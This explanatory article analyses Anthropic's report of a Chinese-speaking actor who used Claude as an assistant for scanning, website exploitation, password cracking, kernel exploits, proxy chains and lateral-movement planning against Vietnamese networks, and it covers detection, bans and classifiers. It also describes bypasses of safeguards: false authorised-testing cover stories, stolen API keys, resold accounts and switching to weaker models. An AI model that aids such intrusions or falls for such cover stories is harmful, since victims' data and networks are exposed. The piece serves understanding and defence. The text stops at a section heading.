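# A Chinese actor's months-long use of Claude against Vietnamese telecom infrastructure

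## The accused actor, the targets and the source of the account

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese threat actor (a person or group that attacks computer systems) had used its AI model Claude for nine months in a hacking campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The targets were major telecom companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. By Anthropic's count, the actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The company thought the campaign was probably meant to gather intelligence.

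The account fills page 18 of Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published on 27 August 2025. The report collects cases in which the company's Threat Intelligence team caught people misusing Claude. The first case, about a criminal who stole data and extorted its owners, runs to seven pages, with mock-ups of the criminal's instructions and ransom notes. The Vietnam case has an introduction, six bullet points on the actor's tasks for Claude, two sentences on impact and a short profile of the actor. It includes no sample prompts and names no victims. Anthropic's post announcing the report summarised three other cases and mentioned the Vietnam case in part of a sentence.

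The account gives no dates either, but the campaign lasted nine months, so the actor must have started at least that long before publication, by about late November 2024 and possibly well before.

### The 14 tactics

ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' aims and methods that MITRE, a US non-profit, builds from observations of real attacks. Security teams use it as a common vocabulary. MITRE describes a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action, such as wanting to steal passwords. A technique is one way of achieving that aim, such as having a program guess passwords until one works.

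Version 17.1 was in force when Anthropic's report appeared, according to MITRE's *Version History*. The list for ordinary computer networks, which MITRE calls "enterprise", then had these 14 tactics:

| Tactic | What the attacker wants to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource development | Get hold of servers, accounts and tools |
| Initial access | Get into the network |
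| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense evasion | Avoid detection |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out |
| Lateral movement | Go from one compromised machine to others in the same network |
| Collection | Gather the data worth having |
| Command and control | Communicate with the compromised machines |
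| Exfiltration | Get the data out |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data |

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of 28 April 2026 has since split defense evasion into "stealth", which covers hiding and looking normal, and "defense impairment", which covers breaking security tools. This brought the number of tactics to 15, and it stayed at 15 in version 20, of 13 October 2026. Anthropic never said which 12 tactics it had counted, so outsiders can't convert its figure exactly, but it would be 12 or 13 out of 15 on the current list.

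Using 12 of the 14 tactics is weaker evidence of a very capable attacker than it may seem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The top score went to GTG-1002, the group behind a largely automated spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar spread. The number of techniques also varied little with skill. The least skilled actors averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to figures in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth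 of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

Counting tactics is also cruder than counting techniques. Anthropic did not say how much Claude had to help with a tactic for it to be counted, and a single request might have been enough.

### Why telecom companies, and why Vietnam

Phone companies are useful targets for spies. Their call records show which number called which, when, for how long and through which mast. From those records alone, an analyst can work out an official's contacts and movements without listening to any calls. Subscriber data links the numbers to names, addresses and identity documents. A phone company's network also carries other people's traffic and connects to ministries, banks and foreign operators, so an intruder may be able to use it to reach them.

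In *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, the security executive Zeltser treats this kind of target list as a clue to who the attacker is. Zeltser's example is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. An official advisory lists its targets as telecom, government, transport, lodging and military networks. Zeltser argues that these sectors have intelligence value, so targeting them suggests an attacker with ties to a government rather than a thief who steals from online shops.

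Government databases fit the same pattern, since a spy service can match citizen records to phone numbers. The agricultural systems are harder to explain. Anthropic mentioned possible implications for Vietnam's economic interests, and information about harvests could be valuable for that reason. But the actor also had Claude write tools for scanning ranges of Vietnamese internet addresses, which can turn up exposed systems of any kind. The actor may have targeted the farm systems simply because they were easy to get into.

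Vietnam has been dealing with hackers from China for well over a decade. Viet Dung Trinh, a doctoral candidate in politics at the University of Queensland, set out the main incidents in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Vietnam's Securitisation of Cybersecurity Under Growing Chinese Cyber Threats*:

- In 2011, after Chinese vessels wrecked the cables of a Vietnamese survey ship, hackers on both sides attacked each other's countries. Someone deleted a news agency's database, and a Chinese flag appeared on a Vietnamese government website.
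- On 30 and 31 May 2015, during the Shangri-La security summit, a Chinese group known as 1937cn attacked about a thousand Vietnamese websites, most of them governmental or educational.
- In July 2016 the same group broke into systems at the Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City airports and at Vietnam Airlines. It displayed messages backing China's claims in the South China Sea and published the private data of airline customers.
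- In 2018 and 2019 a group known as Mustang Panda attacked the information systems of Vietnamese border offices.

Vietnam has also publicly named five groups it regards as backed by China: APT31, APT41, Grayling, Mustang Panda and SharpPanda. Trinh dates this to January 2023. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, a skilled hacking group, usually tied to a state, that pursues chosen targets over a long time. A suspected Vietnamese group, APT32, also targeted China's emergency ministry and the Wuhan authorities between January and April 2020, seeking information about the coronavirus.

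The usual explanation for the Chinese side's actions is China's territorial dispute with Vietnam in the South China Sea. *Cybersecurity Profile 2025* (Nguyen, 2025), a University of Washington country profile, gives this motive, but it relies heavily on Trinh and so adds little independent support.

Trinh lists no incident involving a telecom company, but Vietnam was worried about its phone networks. It turned down Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, for its 5G network because of concern about Chinese state hackers, and Viettel, the largest mobile carrier, developed its own equipment. The 2015 and 2016 attacks also differed from the campaign Anthropic described, because the attackers wanted publicity, while a spy inside a phone company wants to go unnoticed. The closest precedent is probably Mustang Panda's work against the border offices. Anthropic has not tied its actor to that group or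 to any of the others, and the history only makes a Chinese operation against Vietnam unsurprising.

### The grounds for calling the actor Chinese

Attribution is a judgement, supported by evidence, of who is behind an attack. The word can mean identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible, three tasks that Lin (2016) separates in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. Identifying the responsible party raises legal and political questions as well as technical ones.

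Anthropic uses the unqualified heading "Chinese threat actor", but in the profile below it more cautiously describes "characteristics consistent with Chinese APT operations". It cites the actor's tradecraft, its use of Chinese, and targets that match Chinese strategic interests in Southeast Asia.

The most concrete evidence is the actor's language. The actor wrote mainly in Chinese and asked for replies in Chinese. Anthropic quotes one such request, 中文交流, roughly "communicate in Chinese". People tend to ask a tool for answers in the language they read best. The victims in Vietnam would never see these chats, so the actor had little reason to fake a language for them. That makes the requests better evidence than foreign words in malware, which an attacker knows investigators will read. The Cipher Brief recounted that North Korean hackers once wrote fake Russian comments into their malware,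 and that native speakers noticed the mistakes.

But many people outside China speak Chinese. The four characters Anthropic quoted are identical in the mainland's simplified script and Taiwan's traditional script, so they don't show which one the writer used. Anthropic also did not always infer nationality from language. In the same report, its mock-up of an extortionist's instruction file includes a request for Russian, but the company gave that criminal no nationality.

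Language also doesn't show who an actor works for. The Cipher Brief warned that criminals working for a state, or officials moonlighting for themselves, can make an attribution based on language alone wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later, sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. They targeted about fifty organisations and took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Two of them were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. From the outside, such a group could look much like a state hacking unit, and some of its members may have been on their way to joining one.

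Tradecraft, meaning an attacker's working habits, is harder to weigh because Anthropic did not say which habits it had in mind. Such habits can be good evidence. Zeltser gives the example of North Korea's Lazarus Group, which approached victims with fake job offers for so many years that analysts could link new campaigns to it. Anthropic's page names two password-cracking tools, Hydra and hashcat, but anyone can download them for free.

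Attackers also borrow each other's methods. Coda Story reported that British and US intelligence agencies had concluded that Turla, a group linked to the Russian government, used Iranian hacking methods in attacks on 35 countries. The malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged evidence pointing to the Lazarus Group, but US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

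AI weakens this evidence further. In another case in the August 2025 report, Anthropic warned that code written with AI takes on the AI's style, which makes attribution harder. By September 2026 it had gone further, writing that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The profile of the Vietnam actor notes expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, but some of that range may have come from Claude, which the actor used as a technical adviser.

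The targets are stronger evidence of espionage in general than of Chinese espionage, because other governments are also interested in Vietnam. Criminals could have a motive too, since they can sell subscriber data. The phrase "strategic interests in Southeast Asia" is also broad enough to cover almost any large Vietnamese network.

The three grounds are stronger evidence together than separately. A Chinese speaker who spends nine months targeting Vietnamese telecom and government systems is most likely working for or selling to someone in China, and someone faking a Chinese identity would have had to keep up the act in private for all that time. The inference that a Chinese agency was involved is much less secure. Attributions to an agency often rely on internet addresses, servers and reused identities, and Anthropic cited none of these. It may have such evidence, since a company can see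 a good deal about its users' accounts.

Anthropic also gave no confidence level. Zeltser recommends labelling confidence in each attribution as high, moderate or low and saying what would change it, a practice that comes from US intelligence. Anthropic's wording was firmer in its next major case involving China. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", GTG-1002. MITRE was more cautious in its entry on that campaign, describing only a "likely China nexus".

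Anthropic did not name the actor in the Vietnam case or match it to a known group or agency, although on the next page of the report it listed three aliases for a North Korean group and cited internet addresses and domains that other companies had already published. It also gave the actor no GTG number, its internal label for a group it has seen misusing AI. The extortionist (GTG-2002) and a ransomware seller (GTG-5004) both got one. The single-page cases that follow the Vietnam one have no numbers either, so the omission may come from the short format. Without a number, outside researchers cannot tell whether any of the Chinese-speaking groups in Anthropic's later reports are the same people.

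## What the actor used Claude for, stage by stage

Anthropic lists six activities for which the actor used Claude, with a single line on each. It describes Claude as "an assistant" and never says that Claude ran anything on a victim's machine. Any account of how Claude and the human divided the work at each stage is therefore partly an inference from the word "assistant".

### The six activities

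The actor had Claude write Python programs to scan ranges of Vietnamese internet addresses. Organisations often receive their addresses in consecutive blocks, so an attacker who knows a phone company's block can try every address in it. According to MITRE's *Active Scanning*, a simple scan shows which addresses are in use, and a more thorough one can reveal which software and version a machine runs. Machines with outdated software are the obvious targets. Free scanners have existed for decades, so a custom one mostly saves time, for instance by looking only for products the attacker knows how to break into. A human still had to pick the ranges, run the scan and decide which results to follow up.

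Claude helped the actor build tools for breaking into websites by "fuzzing" file uploads. Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of odd inputs to find one that it mishandles. Many sites let visitors upload a photo or a form, and if a site wrongly accepts a program and runs it, the attacker has a foothold on the server. Claude also helped with frameworks for exploiting WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. Such a framework typically bundles attacks on known flaws in WordPress and its add-ons, so the attacker can try them on many sites. Anthropic called these tools "sophisticated" but mentioned no newly discovered flaw. In a 2026 case, by contrast, it described a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented WordPress flaw and got into at least four sites. In the Vietnam case, a human had to choose the sites, run the tools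 and make use of any opening.

The actor also used Claude to help them use Hydra and hashcat, the two password-cracking tools, more effectively. Hydra tries one password after another against a live login. This is risky, according to MITRE's *Brute Force*, because failed attempts can lock accounts. Hashcat works on stolen hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. It scrambles a guess in the same way and checks for a match. Attackers usually do this on their own computers, where the victim can't see it. If the actor was using hashcat to crack real passwords, they probably already had hashes from a machine they had broken into or an earlier leak.

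Anthropic describes Claude's contribution here as "optimizing", which suggests advice on running the tools more than new software. The actor had to obtain the hashes, supply the computing power and try the recovered passwords. Hackers did all this before they had AI. MITRE records that an older group, Dragonfly, used Hydra, and that Salt Typhoon cracked weakly protected passwords from the configuration files of network devices.

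A stolen password or a hacked website often gives an attacker only a limited account. To read other users' files or change system settings, the attacker needs higher privileges. One way to get them is to exploit a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces permissions. MITRE's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* explains that a programming error there can let attackers run their own code. Claude helped with "implementing" such exploits for Linux, the system on most web servers. The word suggests that the actor wanted working code for published flaws, but Anthropic did not say so. To use an exploit of this kind, the actor already had to be able to run programs on the target machine, check that its kernel version was vulnerable, and accept the risk that a bad exploit could crash the machine and alert its owner.

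The actor probably used the proxy chains throughout the operation. A proxy is a machine that passes on someone else's traffic, and when several are chained together, the victim's logs contain only the address of the last one. A careful attacker would set this up before the first scan. Claude helped configure how the chains routed traffic, but the actor still needed the proxy machines themselves, which attackers rent or hijack.

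Claude came closest to directing the attack when it analysed reconnaissance data and planned lateral movement. Scans and break-ins produce long lists of machines, accounts and software, and someone has to work out which of them matter. In a phone company, that might mean finding the server with the subscriber database and a stolen account that can reach it. Claude contributed judgement as well as code here, but it had only the information the actor gave it, so its plans could easily have been wrong. The actor had to decide whether to trust them and then carry them out.

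### An assistant rather than an agent

Anthropic describes Claude as having four roles in the campaign: technical advisor, code developer, security analyst and operational consultant. It does not define them, but they fit the six activities fairly well. Claude was a code developer when it wrote scanners, website tools and exploits, and a technical advisor when it helped with Hydra, hashcat and proxies. A security analyst reads scan results and identifies weak points, while an operational consultant advises on what to do next, such as which machine to attack after the first. The consultant's role is probably the most worrying, because it means the actor was asking Claude about strategy as well as tools.

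An assistant, in this sense, responds to a request and waits for the next one. The actor asks for a scanner, runs it and comes back with the output or an error message. An agent has tools such as a command line, so it can run the scan, read the output, pick a target and try the next step on its own.

In the extortion case in the same August 2025 report, the criminal, GTG-2002, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems, extracted login details from victims' networks, and decided which data to take and how to word the ransom demands. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month. Password cracking allows a closer comparison. The Vietnam actor asked for help with the tools, whereas the attacker in a later breach of Mexican government systems told Claude Code to crack the hashes, according to MITRE.

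Agents have since become normal in the cases Anthropic publishes. In September 2026 it reported that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in its latest collection, and Reuters wrote that humans often acted as overseers. The Vietnam campaign appears to have relied less on agents, but it was not necessarily less harmful. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate questions, since a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it described.

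### Which version of Claude

Anthropic did not say which models or products the actor used, but Claude Code was not yet public when the campaign began, in late November 2024 at the latest. Anthropic released it in a limited preview on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced it as the company's "first agentic coding tool".

The actor had to work without Claude Code for almost three months at least, and longer if the campaign ended well before Anthropic published. During that time, it presumably used the ordinary chat or the API, which lets other programs use Claude. The models were also weaker than later ones. Anthropic's first "reasoning" model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work through a problem at length before it answers, came out on the same day as Claude Code.

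This is consistent with the description of Claude as an assistant but doesn't prove it. A good programmer could have used the API to connect Claude to a command line and build a simple agent, and the actor could have switched to Claude Code in the spring of 2025.

### Counting to 12

Anthropic did not list the 12 tactics or give a number of techniques, so the six activities are the only public evidence of which tactics it counted. The table matches these activities to the 14 tactics that existed at the time, but the matching is an inference and does not come from Anthropic.

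| Activity | Tactics it clearly illustrates | Tactics it may also illustrate |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning tools for Vietnamese addresses | Reconnaissance, resource development | |
| Tools for attacking websites | Initial access, resource development | Execution, persistence |
| Password cracking | Credential access | |
| Linux kernel exploits | Privilege escalation, resource development | |
| Proxy chains | Command and control | Defense evasion |
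| Analysing data and planning lateral movement | Lateral movement | Discovery |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains that resource development includes creating capabilities for later use. A custom attack tool is one such capability, so resource development appears three times. The middle column lists seven different tactics. If Anthropic counted all seven, it gave no clear example of the activity behind the other five in its total.

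Adding the right-hand column brings the total to 11, one short of the 12 tactics (out of 14) that Anthropic counted. The remaining three are collection, exfiltration and impact, so Anthropic must have counted at least one of them, even though none of the six activities involves gathering, removing or damaging data. Collection and exfiltration are the most likely candidates in a spying campaign. If that guess is right, Claude also helped steal data, and Anthropic gave no example of this.

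A stricter count could be below seven. ATT&CK classifies writing an exploit as resource development and using it under another tactic. MITRE lists the two separately in its entry on GTG-1002's campaign, where Claude did both. If the Vietnam actor ran all the tools without Claude, then Claude's work on the scanners, website tools and kernel exploits was all resource development, and its contribution was narrower than the whole campaign.

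Some techniques belong to more than one tactic, so 12 tactics can involve fewer than 12 techniques. In the version of MITRE's ATT&CK framework current at the time, logging in with a stolen account came under four tactics (initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and defense evasion). Even careful analysts get different totals for the same campaign. MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, whereas Anthropic counted 30. MITRE has since added a reconnaissance technique, *Query Public AI Services*, for asking an AI service to help research targets, so a question to a chatbot can now count as a technique by itself.

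### What breadth says about risk

The study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues is the best available check on how to interpret these counts. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years earlier, that breadth might have pointed to a well-resourced and technically mature operation.

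Their risk score adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They chose addition over multiplication so that one missing component would not reduce the score to zero. Someone who has written working malware but has no known victims can still get a substantial score. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Differences in breadth account for only about 7% of the variation in the scores (the square of the 0.27 correlation).

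The stage at which attackers used AI was more informative. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and lateral movement predicted high risk better than any other technique. The Vietnam actor planned lateral movement with Claude and so would probably fall into this group, which is a better reason to take the case seriously than the 12 tactics are. The actor was also somewhat ahead of a shift that Anthropic reported over the year of the study, in which attackers moved from using AI to get into networks towards using it once they were inside.

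This is partly circular, though, because Anthropic devised the score and gave lateral movement one of the highest weights, so accounts that used Claude for lateral movement would tend to score high anyway. Lateral movement needs a check similar to the one Guru and colleagues ran for technical skill, in which they removed skill from the score and found that the ranking of the accounts barely changed.

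Anthropic also chose the sample, keeping only accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail to match to ATT&CK. This probably favoured busy accounts that used many techniques, and the study can't cover attackers Anthropic never caught. The Vietnam actor may well be in the data, since the study begins in March 2025, but Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts.

### How much difference Claude made

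Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic assesses it by speed, scale and depth, but gave no comparison on any of the three for the Vietnam case.

The reported details suggest that Claude only modestly increased the actor's technical ability. The actor could presumably have done most of the listed work alone, only more slowly, unless much of the expertise Anthropic saw came from Claude. By contrast, the ransomware seller in the August 2025 report seemed unable to program the encryption without Claude, yet was selling working ransomware for $400 to $1,200. That report's warning that AI lets people with few technical skills carry out complex attacks fits the seller much better than the Chinese actor.

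A skilled hacker would more likely have gained speed and scale. Custom tools take time to write and debug, and the time saved over nine months might have let a few people do the work of a larger team or go after more targets. It might also have mattered little, because much of the difficulty of an intrusion is finding a way in and staying unnoticed. The apparent break-ins don't show whether Claude made much difference, since hackers were getting into phone companies long before they had AI.

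Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey of security incidents, also concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", according to CGTN (2026), though it warned that this might soon be out of date. Anthropic supplied data for the report, so it is not independent confirmation. But the conclusion fits the methods in the Vietnam case, all of which are older than Claude.

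To measure how much Claude helped the actor, Anthropic would have needed a baseline, such as the actor's earlier operations or the time a similar group took to do the same tasks without AI. It may have had neither, since it sees an attacker's activity only from the first message to Claude.

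## How Anthropic found the actor and what it did

Anthropic found the actor through "ad hoc threat hunting". In threat hunting, human analysts search for hostile activity that automated systems have not flagged, and "ad hoc" suggests a one-off search. After "extensive analysis", the company added monitoring and shared intelligence with "relevant authorities". It also said new detection systems were running to catch similar activity.

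Anthropic described no other response. It did not say what led the analysts to the actor, what the extra monitoring covers, which authorities it told, or whether anyone warned the phone companies. The authorities could be American, Vietnamese or both. In September 2026, by contrast, Anthropic said it had contacted victims as well as governments about thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group.

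### Whether Anthropic banned the actor

Anthropic probably banned the actor's accounts, but neither the August 2025 report nor the post announcing it mentions a ban in this case. Anthropic did say it had banned accounts in other cases, including those of an extortionist, a ransomware seller and a group of North Koreans who held remote jobs under false identities. In the post, Anthropic added that it banned the extortionist's accounts as soon as it discovered the operation.

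The omission may not mean much, because those three cases are the long ones and each ends with a passage on what Anthropic did. The single-page cases have no such passage, and the one on a Russian-speaking malware developer doesn't mention a ban either.

Later publications don't settle the question. The study of 832 banned accounts doesn't identify them. The September 2026 report states that Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case it describes, but those cases start in December 2025.

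Investigators sometimes leave an account open for a while to learn more about its owner. The phrase "additional monitoring" could mean that Anthropic did this, but it could equally mean that Anthropic had banned the actor and was watching for a return.

### How the detection routes compare

A threat hunt usually starts from a lead or a hunch. An analyst might search for accounts that ask about attack tools and mention real networks, then look for others with the same payment details or internet address. Hunting can catch previously unknown offenders, but it takes skilled analysts' time, and they need to know roughly where to look. Anthropic also found the extortionist this way. It then began building a classifier (an automated screening tool) for that kind of activity, which can make similar offenders easier to catch.

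The North Korean group on the following page of the report was much easier to catch. It runs a campaign called "Contagious Interview", which sends software developers fake job offers containing malware. The group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. A program can check a new account's details against a list of indicators of compromise, the technical traces of known attackers, without understanding anything the user writes. The group created four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's systems immediately banned only two of them, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

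Anthropic also found the North Korean remote workers through outside reports. It started with accounts linked to public reporting and found more by exchanging intelligence privately.

Anthropic found the Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, its automated tool for studying how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Clio has Claude summarise large numbers of conversations, leaving out identifying details, and groups the summaries by topic. An analyst who notices a group that looks like malware development can then investigate it. This works without a list of known attackers, but only after the activity has happened. Samples of this developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

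The Vietnam actor was hard for automatic systems to detect. Anthropic was already matching accounts to known infrastructure in October 2024, before the latest date the campaign could have begun, so the actor presumably reached Claude from addresses that weren't on Anthropic's lists. That would not have been difficult for someone who was setting up chains of proxies anyway.

The requests may not have looked unusual, because security testers also write scanners, crack passwords and try out kernel exploits, with the owner's permission. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A single message rarely shows either, and users can lie. For example, the extortionist's instructions to Claude included a cover story about authorised testing under support contracts.

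Months of requests about Vietnamese networks look more suspicious together than any one of them does alone, but a system can detect this only if it connects the requests. Guru and colleagues likewise found that the riskiest actors stood out by how they combined their techniques.

### What the nine months show about detection

The campaign lasted nine months, but Anthropic did not say when it first noticed the actor, so the campaign's length does not show how long it went undetected. Anthropic's analysts might have found the actor in the last week, found the actor early and kept watching, or discovered the campaign after it ended and reconstructed it from stored conversations.

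The reference to threat hunting suggests that automatic screening had failed to identify the actor before the analysts did, but it doesn't show for how long. Anthropic also did not say how many accounts the actor used. This matters because an actor who changed accounts every few weeks would have left only a short and fairly unremarkable history on each one. Spies don't demand ransoms, so the victims also had no reason to complain to anyone about Claude.

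To judge how well detection worked, an outsider would need to know at least when the first alert came and when the actor lost access.

### What a ban achieves

A ban takes away the account, its saved conversations and any credit on it. That could seriously set back someone as dependent on Claude as the ransomware seller. The Vietnam actor would have lost less, and every scanner and exploit Claude had already written would still have worked.

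Banned users can also come back. The best figures on this concern a different offence, in which Chinese AI companies used fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, went through 273 accounts in ten days. Few hackers have Alibaba's resources, but they may need only one working account.

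Some users reach Claude without their own account, through resellers known as "transfer stations". These resellers create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then pass on their customers' requests. If Anthropic bans one account, the reseller can switch the customer to another. Buyers risk being cheated. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model and stole their login details.

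Attackers also steal API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use Claude at the company's expense. The French-speaking hacktivist who exploited the WordPress flaw ran a month-long campaign in 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist built one tool to search public software packages for exposed keys and another to rotate among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. The campaign broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Banning the account tied to a stolen key would mainly punish the victim. It is better to cancel the key, but someone has to notice the theft first.

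A banned user can also switch to another model. Zhipu's staff stopped targeting the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, after its safeguards interfered. They switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic has tried to make it harder for banned users to return. Where possible, it attributes suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail.

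### Access from China

Anthropic did not say where the actor was or how they got access to Claude. If the actor was in China, they were not supposed to have access, because Anthropic already excluded companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

On 4 September 2025, eight days after the threat report, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the exclusion to organisations controlled from such countries, including any more than 50% owned by companies based there, wherever they operate. Chinese firms had been getting around the old rule through foreign subsidiaries.

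Anthropic's announcement mentions neither Vietnam nor any hacking case, although the timing suggests a connection. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and help intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to build military applications or train competing models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the *Financial Times* the aim was to curb Beijing's military and intelligence use of the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also been publicly calling for technological sanctions on China.

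The change would probably have made little difference to the Vietnam actor, because it concerns who owns a company, and a hacker who lies about their location can also lie about their employer. Anthropic still had trouble checking who its users were in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

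### Blocking requests as they arrive

Anthropic now relies more on blocking dangerous requests, which it can do without knowing who sent them. Guru and colleagues reported that by June 2026 the company had real-time safeguards on its most capable models to stop prohibited activity such as ransomware development. It was also expanding its classifiers to detect the techniques its riskiest users favoured.

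Fable has the strictest version. Smaller AI systems check each exchange as it happens and block the model's response if the request or the answer looks dangerous. Because these systems make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer attackers through but blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

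The categories Anthropic published for Fable 5 in July 2026 suggest how these classifiers would treat the Vietnam actor, but the matching below is an inference.

| The actor's activity | Likely category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning tools | Low-risk dual use | Often allowed, but often blocked as a precaution |
| Tools for attacking websites | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Password cracking | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
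| Linux kernel exploits | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Proxy chains | Benign networking or prohibited attack infrastructure | Depends on the apparent purpose |
| Planning lateral movement | High-risk dual use | Blocked |

So Fable should refuse most of what the actor wanted, even from a new account or a stolen key, though it is harder to say how reliably. According to SC Media, Anthropic announced that the safeguards had blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them, and that more than 1,000 hours of deliberate attempts had produced a handful of successful bypasses. Anthropic wrote that none was a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that method more than 99% of the time but raises more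 false alarms in routine coding.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable in the cases it published in September 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Fable had been continuously available only since 1 July and the cases end in August. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and may not have needed Fable. Anthropic has since added similar safeguards to more of its models. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, have safeguards that "block most cyber work".

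The newest measurements are more about false alarms than attackers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks isn't evidence of that, because blocks would also fall if more attackers got through. When Fable blocks a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a user may still get some help.

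Blocking this much security work also hinders defenders, including people who protect phone networks. Anthropic lets them apply for looser safeguards, and on 6 October 2026 it split this access into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the lowest tier as suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure and open to individuals who verify their identity. Only organisations can get the second tier, which covers authorised attacks on their own systems, or the third, which covers testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews third-tier applications with the US government.

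A verified account would be worth stealing, and the rules partly reflect this. With some exceptions, members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. The lowest tier currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't allow static or long-lived keys.

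## How the disclosure was received and how far it can be checked

### Did the actor get in?

Anthropic described the outcome in two ways on the same day. In the full report, it wrote that the actor "appears to have compromised" major Vietnamese telecom providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. In the post announcing the report, it called the case "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure" and did not mention the government databases or agricultural systems.

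The post and the full report can both be true, since every successful break-in starts as an attempt. But someone who read only the post would probably conclude that the phone companies had kept the actor out. The report is the better guide because it covers the case at greater length. The post is loosely worded elsewhere too. It describes the extortionist as "targeting" at least 17 organisations, while the report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" them. The mismatch on Vietnam may therefore just be careless summarising.

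Sriram gave a third version in the Reuters story *Anthropic thwarts hacker attempts to misuse Claude AI for cybercrime*, writing that Anthropic's internal systems "had stopped the attacks". That can't be true of the whole report, because the extortionist stole medical and financial records and the ransomware seller had products on the market. It fits only the North Korean group that gave up before sending Claude a prompt. The story also mentions influence campaigns, which aren't among the report's ten case studies, and doesn't mention Vietnam. It is therefore poor evidence that anyone stopped the Vietnam campaign.

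Bloomberg, by contrast, overstated Anthropic's claim. Its story, which The Star ran as *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025), said the actor used Claude "to compromise" the Vietnamese targets, omitting Anthropic's qualifier "appears".

### What Anthropic could see

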